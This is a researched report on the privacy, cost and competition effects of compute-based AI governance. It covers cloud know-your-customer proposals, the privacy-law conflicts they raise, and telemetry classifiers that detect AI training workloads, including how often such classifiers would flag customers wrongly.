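# Privacy and market-competition costs of compute-based AI governance

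## What is compute-based AI governance, and what might it cost?

Compute-based AI governance is the use of rules about computing power, or "compute", to influence who develops artificial intelligence and what they do with it. A government might require companies that rent out compute to check who their customers are, or stop a manufacturer from shipping its fastest chips to a rival country. The standard account is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Its nineteen authors argue that compute is an unusually good place to intervene, and they also discuss at length what could go wrong. Several of them worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Four of the nineteen wrote a summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), in which they tell readers that it is healthy to suspect a bias towards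 AI developers.

The costs arise because every such rule requires someone to look at what other people do with their computers or to decide who may have computers.

### From chip designer to end user

An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. This work, called compute, can be measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Training with more compute has reliably produced better models, and Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Running a finished model to answer a request, called inference, takes far less compute than training, but a popular product does it constantly. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and the other half for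 research and training, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.

This work runs on AI chips, which are data-centre processors that do huge numbers of calculations at the same time. Most descend from the graphics chips in video game machines. Developers link thousands of them into a cluster. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule that covers only AI chips doesn't apply to phones and laptops.

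Three companies dominate AI chip production. Nvidia, an American firm, designs chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, manufactures other firms' designs and has a near-monopoly on producing AI chips, according to Fortune (2024). TSMC relies on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print tiny circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, according to Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026).

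Nvidia's share depends on the measure. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) cites industry estimates that Nvidia has around 80% of the market for high-end data centre chips, while *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026) puts its share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. The second measure probably includes chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, which barely count towards market sales.

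Most finished chips end up with a few very large buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls such companies hyperscalers. All except Meta are also cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet.

The best-known AI developers mostly rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The user is at the end of the chain, and may be a person typing a question into a chatbot or a bank that has built a model into its software.

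Google designs chips, owns them, rents them out and runs its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. A rule that made cloud providers learn more about their biggest customers' training runs would therefore give Google information about Anthropic, which is both a customer and a direct competitor. Cloud customers already want assurance that the provider is not stealing their intellectual property, which Sastry and colleagues list among the difficulties of monitoring.

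### Why compute appeals to regulators

Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. OpenAI reported about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI equates to the power use of 1.5 million average American homes. The world's AI chips together need more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Satellites can usually find buildings on that scale, but they cannot show which customer is using the machines or for what, and most data centres run ordinary computing alongside AI. To learn that much, a regulator needs the data centre's owner to monitor its customers and report on them, which creates the privacy problem.

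Compute can also be withheld. Two users cannot use the same computing power at once, and whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access to it. Nobody can cut off access to a published algorithm or dataset once copies are in circulation. The United States relies on this property of compute when it bans exports of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips to China, which Koh attributes to fears of military use.

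The compute used in a training run can also be calculated by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the running time. Sastry and colleagues put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the industry's main AI chip in 2023 and 2024, at 990 trillion operations a second, and they assume that training achieves 30% of it. On those figures, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the 2 × 10²⁵ they quote for OpenAI's GPT-4.

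Cloud providers already know how many chips their customers use and for how long, since they commonly bill by the chip-hour. Outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database draws on company reports, analysts and the press, and converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" according to its speed. Most of its 90% confidence ranges span a factor of about two. A government that wants more precise figures has to get them from the companies, which like to keep them private.

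The last attraction of regulating compute is that few firms supply it. A regulator can reach most of the world's AI compute through a handful of companies instead of inspecting thousands of developers. This concentration also raises competition concerns, because a duty placed on these firms can give them knowledge of their customers, or a reason to turn some away, and those customers have few other suppliers.

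The number of people a rule affects depends on where it sets its lower limit. Epoch AI's median estimates for five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By then, chip makers had delivered more than 15 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Some of the rest had not yet been installed, and some ran advertising and search at Meta and Google, but much AI compute is clearly part of the business of companies not known for building frontier models (the most capable models of their time).

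A treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require monitoring of any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia sells H100s in servers of eight, so a university department with three of these servers would be over the threshold.

### Three uses of compute in policy

Sastry and colleagues distinguish three things that governments can do with compute.

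- **Visibility** is seeing who is building what. In an international chip registry, for instance, makers and resellers would record every transfer of an AI chip, so that officials knew who held how many.
- **Allocation** is steering compute towards some projects or countries and away from others. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, give the example of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, a US programme that offers researchers access to compute.
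- **Enforcement** is preventing or punishing violations of a rule. Manufacturers could build chips that make fast connections to only a small number of other chips, so that nobody could assemble them into a cluster big enough to train a frontier model. No such chip existed when Heim and colleagues described the idea in 2024.

These categories overlap. A government that cuts off a developer's compute for breaking a safety rule is both allocating and enforcing. Even subsidies, which look gentle, can have side effects. Sastry and colleagues observe that subsidies given as credits with existing cloud companies are quick to set up but can strengthen the largest providers.

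### Four harms

The fifth section of their paper lists four unintended consequences: loss of personal privacy, leaks of sensitive commercial and strategic information, wider economic damage, and centralised power. The paper argues that these could happen but does not quantify any of them.

The privacy argument is that so much of life now passes through computers, including people's health, money, politics and friendships, that any view into computing activity could expose some of it. But Sastry and colleagues note that most of the measures they discuss target companies that develop models, not consumers. They think an identity check limited to direct buyers of very large amounts of compute would put almost no privacy burden on consumers. That seems right as long as the threshold stays high, but not everyone wants it high, as the 16-chip proposal shows.

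Leaks of commercial information are a more immediate worry for the firms. Leading developers often conceal how much compute went into a model, because rivals could use the figure to work out the cost of catching up. They keep some of the details that regulators might want secret even from most of their own staff. Cloud providers are similarly secretive about the location and computing capacity of their large data centres. A regulator that collected all this would become a valuable target for spies, and Sastry and colleagues point out that information could also leak without hacking if an official left for a job at a competing firm.

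Personal privacy and business confidentiality need different protections, though they are easily confused. Privacy protects people, who may not know that anyone is computing with their data, while confidentiality protects firms, which usually know what they have disclosed and can negotiate or sue. Suppose a hospital rents chips to train a model on patient records. A report of how many chips it used, and for how long, reveals something about the hospital's plans but nothing about any patient. Inspecting the training data would expose information about both. An identity check may put a named employee's identity documents in the provider's files while revealing little about the project.

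Compute governance could damage the economy, the argument goes, because people can mostly use computers without asking anyone's permission, and this freedom has driven much of the growth in digital technology. Sastry and colleagues cite research by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that put the digital economy at 10% of American output. That figure shows how much of the economy bad rules could affect, but it is little help in estimating the cost of any particular rule. They are more specific about how rules could cause harm. A cap on chip production, for example, would probably raise the price of compute and do the most harm to those who already struggle to afford it.

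Regulation can impose two kinds of economic cost. Compliance cost is what a firm spends to obey a rule, such as on lawyers, software and staff to check documents. Loss of competition harms customers through higher prices or worse service when a rule leaves them with fewer suppliers. Compliance costs can reduce competition by weighing more heavily on small firms. If obeying a rule costs every provider $1 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue loses 0.01% of it, and a company with $10 million loses 10%. But either cost can also occur without much of the other. An export ban may involve little paperwork and still remove the leading seller from an entire country. An expensive duty that falls on all firms in proportion to their size may leave competition much as it was.

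Centralised power is the broadest of the four harms. If officials can switch off chips remotely, so can anyone who steals or subverts the mechanism. There are political risks too, since companies may capture the regulator and use it against their rivals, or a government may use its control of compute to suppress dissent. Sastry and colleagues contrast these dangers with a present in which control over computation is "fairly widely distributed". That is fair for computing in general, but five companies own 71% of AI compute, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge how concentrated AI chips and large data centres are. The realistic comparison for AI compute is therefore between private concentration and some mixture of private and public concentration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relays a warning that countries with little compute have less say in how AI develops, and that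 those with none have few prospects of governing AI through compute.

### Who sees or controls what

A rule can risk different harms from this list, depending largely on what information is shared and with whom. The table shows the typical arrangement for five kinds of rule. "Telemetry" here means automatic measurements of hardware activity, such as power draw and network traffic, but not the content of the work.

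| Kind of rule | What companies see | What the government sees or controls |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The cloud provider learns who the customer is and who owns or pays for the account | Officials see these records if the provider must report them or produce them on request |
| Workload monitoring | The cloud provider reads telemetry or, in intrusive versions, the customer's code and data | Officials receive a report on the kind of job, or only a verdict on whether it broke a rule |
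| Location verification | Whoever runs the check, such as the chip maker, learns roughly where a chip is | Officials learn whether the chip is where its owner declared it to be |
| Compute thresholds | The developer adds up its own FLOP, and its cloud provider may be able to check the sum | Officials learn who has crossed the line and can attach duties to crossing it |
| Export licences | The seller collects details of the buyer, the destination and the intended use | Officials see the application and decide whether the sale goes ahead |

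Much of the technical research in this field tries to reduce what is listed in the last two columns. Cloud providers can already see how many chips a customer uses, of what type, when, and with how much internet traffic. Heim and colleagues note that providers can often use this information to tell training from inference, because a cluster that serves the public needs constant traffic, while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) extends this approach with a classifier, a program that sorts workloads by their telemetry, and presents it as a step towards "minimally invasive options" for regulators.

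*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is less optimistic. It argues that the tensions over privacy and national sovereignty are structural, so better engineering alone cannot remove them. Both positions can be true. With a good classifier, customers don't have to show their code, but someone still has to decide which workloads count as suspicious, who is told about them, and what happens to a customer flagged by mistake.

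## What do identity checks on cloud customers cost in privacy and money?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is the most detailed plan so far for finding out who rents computing power. The bureau (BIS), which is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule that would require American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The rule never took effect, so the only evidence about its cost comes from forecasts, one by BIS and others by people who wanted the rule changed.

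### From sign-up to cut-off

The plan combined two presidential orders with different aims. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021. It targeted foreign hackers, who could rent an American server, attack from it and move to another before investigators identified them. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, connect the order to the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which attackers linked to Russia got into US government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. An early attempt to write the rules stalled after industry objected. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 then added the aim of learning when foreigners use American clouds to train large AI models.

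The proposal covered infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the basic kind of cloud service, in which customers rent processing, storage or networking and run software of their choice on it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, notes that this includes both virtual servers that share a machine and whole machines set aside for one client. The proposal also covered free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors. It set no minimum size, so it covered a foreign student renting one small server for a blog as well as a company renting ten thousand AI chips.

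A provider would first have to work out which customers were foreign. If the customer was a company, it would also have to identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who had substantial control or held at least 25% of the company. It would collect each foreign customer's or owner's name, address, email address, phone number and means of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It would also record the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome. Providers could choose how to verify identities, but would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

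The provider would keep most of this information in case law enforcement asked for it. BIS would receive an annual certificate giving the number of customers, a description of the provider's foreign business, the names of its foreign resellers and the number of foreign accounts it could not verify.

Foreign resellers, which rent American cloud capacity and sell it on, would have to run the same checks, and the American provider would be responsible for making sure they did. It would collect their written procedures and drop any reseller that it knew had not fixed a failing within 30 days. BSA (2024), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, objected that providers cannot see into a reseller's systems to judge whether it is making an honest effort.

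Customer records would routinely go straight to the government only for large training runs. A provider that knew, or had good reason to believe, that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help hackers would have 15 days to report it. The report would give the customer's identity details and security practices, along with the training run's estimated number of operations, start and end dates and type of chip. It would also include any unauthorised access in the past four years to the customer's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). BIS put off deciding how large a model had to be.

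The Commerce Secretary could also order providers to refuse or restrict accounts. An order might cover one foreign person with a pattern of misuse, or everyone in a country where many attackers using American clouds were based. It would last up to a year and could be renewed. The Secretary would first have to consider the harm to legitimate business and to the competitive position of American providers. Allison and Triolo still expected other governments to be wary, because those governments would have no clear idea of how Washington made such decisions.

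Providers could avoid the identity checks by running an approved abuse-detection programme that monitors accounts for suspicious activity. BIS would count voluntary cooperation with investigators in their favour. This might leave customers with less privacy, because their activity can reveal more about them than their identity does.

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. BIS appears never to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the basis for the training reports, but he left his own 2021 order in place. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy of the text from March 2025. An export rule of November 2026 has since introduced some customer checks by making licence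 duties depend on where a data centre customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### The official estimate

BIS estimated that identity checks would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies it would be regulating. The low figure is based on 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

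BIS was also unsure how many customers would need checking. It assumed that each provider would open 100 to 1,000 such accounts a year, and that each check would take a manager 20 minutes at $118 an hour, or about $39. In the low case, 20 of the 25 providers need a new programme and carry out 2,000 checks a year in total. In the high case, all 1,837 companies need one and carry out about 1.8 million.

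The total cost works out to about $135 per new account in the low case and $93 in the high case. The check itself accounts for less than half of that. The rest pays for writing, revising and certifying the procedures, educating resellers and handling reports.

These overheads are hardest on small firms. In the high case, the average company pays about $93,000 a year, and nearly $40,000 of that goes on revising its written programme, regardless of how many customers it has. A reseller with $1 million in revenue would spend more than 9% of it on compliance. BIS considered exempting small firms but decided against it because it thought attackers could use them to reach the whole network. It did allow American resellers to adopt their supplier's programme, which would save them money but make them a little more dependent on that supplier.

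The estimate is probably too low for the largest providers. BIS says four of them dominate the market, and 1,000 new foreign accounts a year seems very few for a company that sells computing worldwide. The calculation also leaves out existing foreign accounts, which the rule covered, and any business lost to foreign competitors. BSA warns that providers would have to assess documents in many languages by hand and search for the owners of every corporate customer. That makes 20 minutes look optimistic, but BSA offers no estimate of its own.

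Some of the arithmetic is also doubtful. BIS estimates the government's own cost at $409,200, but the inputs it lists (500 notifications, each taking two officials ten hours at $102.30 an hour) multiply to $1.02 million. BIS put no dollar value on the benefits because it lacked data on the attacks that the rule might prevent.

### Checking Americans to find foreigners

A rule about foreigners also affects Americans, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. BSA makes this complaint on behalf of providers, and the Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) does so on behalf of users. The proposal largely supports their complaint. BIS expected providers to collect basic data from every prospective customer and to take reasonable care in checking anyone who claimed to be American.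 Once a provider had established that a customer and all its owners were American, the other duties no longer applied. BIS did not require the provider to delete the data it had already collected, but invited comments on whether it should.

BIS believed that many providers already collected this information. But companies that responded to an earlier consultation in 2021 said they normally asked for an email address and a payment method, and that their practices beyond that varied. For many users, then, providers would start verifying names and addresses and keeping records of connections for years.

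The Consumer Choice Center worries most about theft. Many companies would hold card numbers, addresses and access logs that would attract hackers, and some of these companies are too small to have much of a security team. BSA shares this concern, and points out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which belongs to the same department as BIS, advises organisations to collect only the data they need and to keep it only while they need it. BSA wanted companies to keep records for no more than 90 days. BIS argued that investigators needed the full two years, and wanted the records protected by encryption and restricted access. Nobody has shown how many investigations depend on records more than 90 days old, so the choice between the two periods is guesswork.

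The Consumer Choice Center's free-speech objection is weaker. The Center warns of a threat to online speech in the title of its comment and lists private uses of rented servers, such as storing personal documents or running a virtual private network, but it never explains how the rule would suppress speech. A better argument is that a foreign dissident who publishes from an American server might reasonably fear a file that links a legal name to every login. The Center also predicts, without evidence, that the rule would drive most Americans away from domestic services.

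### Conflicts with privacy law

In the United States, the main legal problem was with the reports on training runs. With a few exceptions, the Stored Communications Act bars cloud providers from giving customer records to the government without legal process. BSA explains that the government needs a subpoena for basic details such as a name and payment method, a court order for other records, and a warrant for the content of communications. The training reports would contain the basic details and more, and BIS would receive them without legal process. BSA concluded that the rule appeared to violate the Act.

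The Consumer Choice Center also argues that giving the government customer information without a judge's order or any suspicion of a crime breaches the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. BSA's argument is probably stronger. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment protection for records held by their bank, and although it has since made exceptions, that precedent favours the government. BSA relies instead on an Act of Congress, which an agency's regulation cannot normally override. The Act does allow disclosure with the customer's consent, and providers might have written consent into their terms of service, but this would have given customers little protection because they would have had to agree to get an account.

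Providers also lacked much of the information that BIS wanted. Many limit their own access to customers' systems, often because a contract requires it, so they would not know whether somebody had stolen a customer's model weights. BSA suggested that foreign customers should report their large training runs to the US government, and that providers should only confirm that they had done so. Allison and Triolo describe an international version, in which developers report to their own governments and those governments share selected information. Either arrangement would solve most of the problem with the Act and spare developers from describing their training plans to a cloud company that may be a competitor.

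European law complicates identity checks on cloud customers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as that purpose requires. The company also needs a legal ground for collecting the data. A legal obligation counts as a ground only if it comes from the EU or a member state, so an American rule does not qualify. A provider would need another ground, as well as a further justification for sending the data to the United States.

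BIS dealt with this in one sentence, saying that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. But when the customer is an individual, the information seems to be protected, since names, home addresses and usually internet addresses are personal data under the GDPR. BSA warned that keeping records for two years could cause friction with allies that take data minimisation seriously. Allison and Triolo saw a larger risk that privacy activists would use the rule as another reason to challenge the legality of EU-US data flows in general.

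A group of French AI experts told President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere. Allison and Triolo suspect this position partly reflects the influence of Mistral, a French AI developer with access to Macron, but they think other allies probably have similar concerns.

### How many customers each design would reach

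A few months before BIS published its proposal, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a much narrower scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Their checks would apply only above a compute threshold, set to cover the development of frontier models but exempt other developers. The government would adjust the threshold as the technology changed. Providers would keep records on customers above it and report those that seemed high-risk.

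BSA similarly suggested a threshold for the training reports. It proposed 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in Executive Order 14110, and admitted that this would miss powerful smaller models and catch some large computing jobs unrelated to AI. At the chip speed and efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, a training run of that size takes about 43,000 H100s for 90 days. The 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 could handle about 350 such runs at a time if they did nothing else. The number of cloud customers training at this scale must be far smaller, because much of that hardware serves users or belongs to companies that train their own models on it.

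| Design | Whom it covers | Approximate reach |
|---|---|---|
| BIS identity checks | Every foreign customer, after a first check on all customers | 2,000 to 1.8 million new foreign accounts a year, on BIS's assumptions |
| BIS training reports | Foreign customers training large models that could help hackers | A handful of companies at first, according to Allison and Triolo |
| BSA's limit on training reports | Foreign customers using more than 10²⁶ FLOP | At most a few hundred at a time, and probably far fewer |
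| Egan and Heim's scheme | Customers near the frontier of AI development | About the same as BSA's limit if the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP |

The designs differ because they serve different purposes. A high threshold works for frontier AI, since nobody can train a frontier model on one small server, but it would be useless against the hackers whom Executive Order 13984 was meant to stop, because they need hardly any compute. BSA therefore asked BIS to write two separate rules.

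Feldgoise and Dohmen, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, also advised BIS to separate the two parts, going ahead with the identity checks but holding back the AI reports until allies had agreed to matching rules. Otherwise, they argued, AI developers with good or bad intentions would have a reason to move to providers outside the United States. Developers had alternatives, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google held only about two-thirds of the world market for this kind of cloud service in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo. Feldgoise and Dohmen also asked BIS to explain more clearly what risk the AI reports would reduce, and to use a compute threshold to define a large model.

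Their advice would have kept the identity checks, the part of the plan that affects by far the most people. They defend the checks as a way for providers to identify potentially malicious customers, but accept that the checks have limits. The checks would achieve little if hackers could easily pass them under a false identity, as some respondents to the 2021 consultation expected.

### The experience of banks

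Banks have checked identities for decades to stop money laundering. The programme BIS proposed has the same name as the one American banks must run, a "customer identification program", and uses the same 25% ownership threshold. Banks' experience is therefore the best available guide to what such a rule costs in practice, although banks also monitor their customers' transactions, which the basic cloud rule did not require.

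The US Government Accountability Office (2020), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, estimated what 11 American banks spent on complying with anti-money-laundering rules in 2018. Compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Verifying customers' identities made up 29% of compliance costs on average. On those figures, identity checks cost even a small bank well under 1% of its operating expenses. As in BIS's estimate, the total cost is modest but falls more heavily on small firms.

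It is less clear whether the money is well spent. The same study surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% of their personnel had used the banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that the whole system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs over a hundred times what it recovers. These findings are compatible because a record may help solve a case even if most dirty money gets through. Pol's comparison with recovered funds also leaves out any crimes that the checks deter. The banking evidence suggests that cloud customers' identity records would probably help investigators after an attack, but it gave BIS little reason to expect the records to prevent many attacks.

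Bank identity checks also shut out honest people. In the World Bank's *Global Findex Database 2017*, about a fifth of adults without an account gave a lack of documents as one of the reasons. BIS took some care to avoid this by not insisting on national identity numbers and by requiring providers to offer some form of redress to legitimate customers who failed verification. But BSA lists penalties that include criminal fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years, and a provider facing those would be tempted to turn away any doubtful customer who spent only a few dollars a month. The people most at risk would be individuals and small firms in countries where official papers are hard to get. A threshold as high as Egan and Heim's would avoid nearly all of this harm, since a company that can afford to rent 43,000 AI chips can usually prove its identity.

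## How much does monitoring of AI workloads reveal about a firm?

A cloud provider can learn from an identity check who is renting its chips, but not what the customer does with them. To know whether a company is training a frontier model, a regulator has to learn something about its workloads, the computing jobs it runs. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud providers find this out on the government's behalf, as banks do in watching for suspicious payments. To see what providers already collect, the researchers held six interviews with providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones.

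Providers know a lot about how customers use the machines but very little about the content of the work. The table lists kinds of monitoring from least to most intrusive. Its last column assumes that a rival has obtained the information.

| Kind of monitoring | Does the provider already do it? | What a regulator could learn | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Yes | How many chips a customer rents, of what type and for how long | The customer's budget, the largest training run it could attempt, and roughly when the run will end |
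| Telemetry | Mostly, though readings from inside each machine vary by provider | How hard the chips work and how they communicate | Delays in a training run, some features of the model, and demand for a finished product |
| Automatic classification | Some providers study workload patterns to improve their service | Whether a job is training, inference or something else | When a company stops training a model and starts selling it |
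| Inspection of code or data | No, and many providers design their systems to prevent it | Almost anything about the job | The model's design and training data, and possibly the model itself |

### Billing records

Besides the chip-hours they bill for, many providers measure how much data goes in and out. Heim and colleagues consider these records very hard for a customer to falsify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates their use in regulation as "currently deployable", the highest of its four readiness levels.

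Suppose a start-up reserves 4,000 H100s for 60 days. At the chip speed and 30% efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, the cluster will perform about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The booking limits the training run to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP even at perfect efficiency, which nobody achieves. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the start-up will spend $11.5 million. A rival who saw the booking would know the budget and could guess that a new model might appear soon after the 60 days ended.

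The rival would learn much less about the model's design. Training a model with N parameters (its internal numbers) on D tokens (words or parts of words) takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. The start-up's 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore mean 230 billion parameters and 4.5 trillion tokens, or about 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. A competitor would like to know which, because the smaller model would be far cheaper to run. The start-up might also have spent the 60 days on dozens of small experiments instead of a single model.

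Billing records are also incomplete, because a provider cannot see what a customer runs in its own data centre or buys from other providers. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could exchange information to add up a developer's total use, but warn that this raises commercial and antitrust problems. Those problems look serious, because the largest providers would be telling one another how much each sells to the same AI developers, and competition authorities usually try to stop rivals from sharing such information.

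Heim and colleagues also want governments to use anonymised totals to plan research policy and see who lacks access to compute. Totals would protect a university laboratory that is one of hundreds of customers, but would hide little about a developer that accounts for most of a provider's AI business.

### Telemetry

Providers measure power draw and the traffic between machines to keep their clusters running. Some also record what happens inside each machine, such as how busy the chips' processing cores and memory are. A customer who rents "bare metal", a machine on which the customer controls all the software, can keep the provider out of the machine. The provider still runs the network and supplies the electricity, so it can still measure traffic and power draw.

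With these readings, an observer can estimate how much computing a customer actually did, not just the most it could have done. A frontier training run keeps tens of thousands of chips at a fairly steady load, so sudden drops might show a rival that the run had stalled. The pattern of traffic between chips depends on how the developer has divided the model among them, which leading developers put a lot of engineering effort into getting right. When a model is serving customers, the load depends on how many copies are running and how fast they work, so a rival could estimate how quickly a product was gaining users.

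More detailed measurements can reveal some of a model's design. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes two examples from earlier research. WAVE, a monitoring system published in 2026, reads detailed counters inside the chip and identifies families of inference workload with 87% to 93% accuracy. Maia and colleagues showed in 2022 that the magnetic field around a graphics chip's power cable can reveal the structure of the model it is running. Neither method is part of ordinary cloud monitoring, and the software that WAVE uses makes a workload take more than ten times as long. But they make it hard to promise that hardware measurements will never expose anything about a model. Heim and colleagues note a similar risk that some readings from inside a machine could reveal details of the customer's data.

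Less detailed measurements protect customers' privacy better but may lead to more questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that power draw alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular modelling or financial calculations. It found no published estimate of how often a power-based test would flag the wrong customer. A regulator who saw only electricity use would have to ask each large user what it was doing.

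Privacy law gives companies little protection from this monitoring. Heim and colleagues point out that the GDPR protects individuals and puts fewer limits on data about companies, which they think simplifies matters because nearly all frontier developers are companies. The secrecy of a developer's telemetry therefore depends mainly on its contract with the provider and on trade secret law. These contracts would probably have to change, because Heim and colleagues say providers should state in their terms of service how they will collect, store and use the telemetry.

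### A test of automatic classification

A classifier can reduce how much information leaves the provider, because the regulator only needs to see the classifier's label for each job, such as "training" or "inference".

Earlier classifiers had reached 95% accuracy on a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads from an MIT computing cluster. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to commercial clouds. Researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware, so the jobs were probably more alike than those of real customers. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* added that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers on deliberately disguised workloads.

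*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reported such a test in June 2026. Its two researchers did 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference runs and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers tried to disguise the job as something else.

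Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia's standard software provides without slowing the chip: two measures of how busy the chip and its memory were, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including averages, variability and how regularly the readings rose and fell. They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of 400 decision trees, and tested it on runs left out of training.

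The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads. The paper also reports 100% accuracy on undisguised workloads when the classifier had been trained on data from the same model of chip. That is hard to reconcile with the false flags, since none of the inference or other non-training work was disguised. Perhaps training a classifier to detect disguised training also makes it flag more ordinary inference. The 3.06% rate is the safer estimate of how often an innocent customer's workloads would be flagged.

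Disguising training made the classifier less accurate, but it still detected an average of 95.2% of training that used a kind of disguise that was new to it. When the researchers designed disguises with full knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked, average detection of the unfamiliar ones fell to between 43% and 87%. A government that relied on such a tool would therefore need to keep the tool's details secret, which would make it harder for customers to challenge a wrong result.

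The larger uncertainty is whether the results hold for frontier training, which uses tens of thousands of chips. No run in the study used more than eight. The researchers expect bigger runs to be easier to recognise because the chips have to communicate so much, and the results with several chips give some support for this. They also tested only Nvidia chips and assumed that nobody had tampered with the readings.

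The classifier has no access to the customer's code, training data, model weights or training settings, but the raw readings reveal more than the label. One of the 166 statistics measures a regular rhythm in power use that can mark each complete pass through the training data. Someone who knew how long each pass took and could estimate the processing speed could roughly calculate the dataset's size. A rival would learn less about a frontier model this way, because developers usually make few passes through such large datasets.

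The simplest protection would be to delete the readings soon after classifying them. The classifier is almost as accurate with five seconds of data as with thirty, so it doesn't need a long history. But a customer who disputed a flag would then have no record to cite as evidence.

### Why most alarms could be false

An accurate classifier can still be wrong about most of the workloads it flags. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 workloads, of which 10 are large training runs. A classifier that catches 99% of the large runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 10 correct flags and 100 false ones, so only about 9% of its flags will be correct.

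This happens because large training runs are rare. In the telemetry study, 97% of the classifier's positive results were correct, but training made up 62% of the runs. Frontier training would make up a much smaller share of a cloud provider's jobs. The table shows how the result changes with the error rates and the number of jobs the provider checks.

| Classifier | Jobs checked | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
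|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
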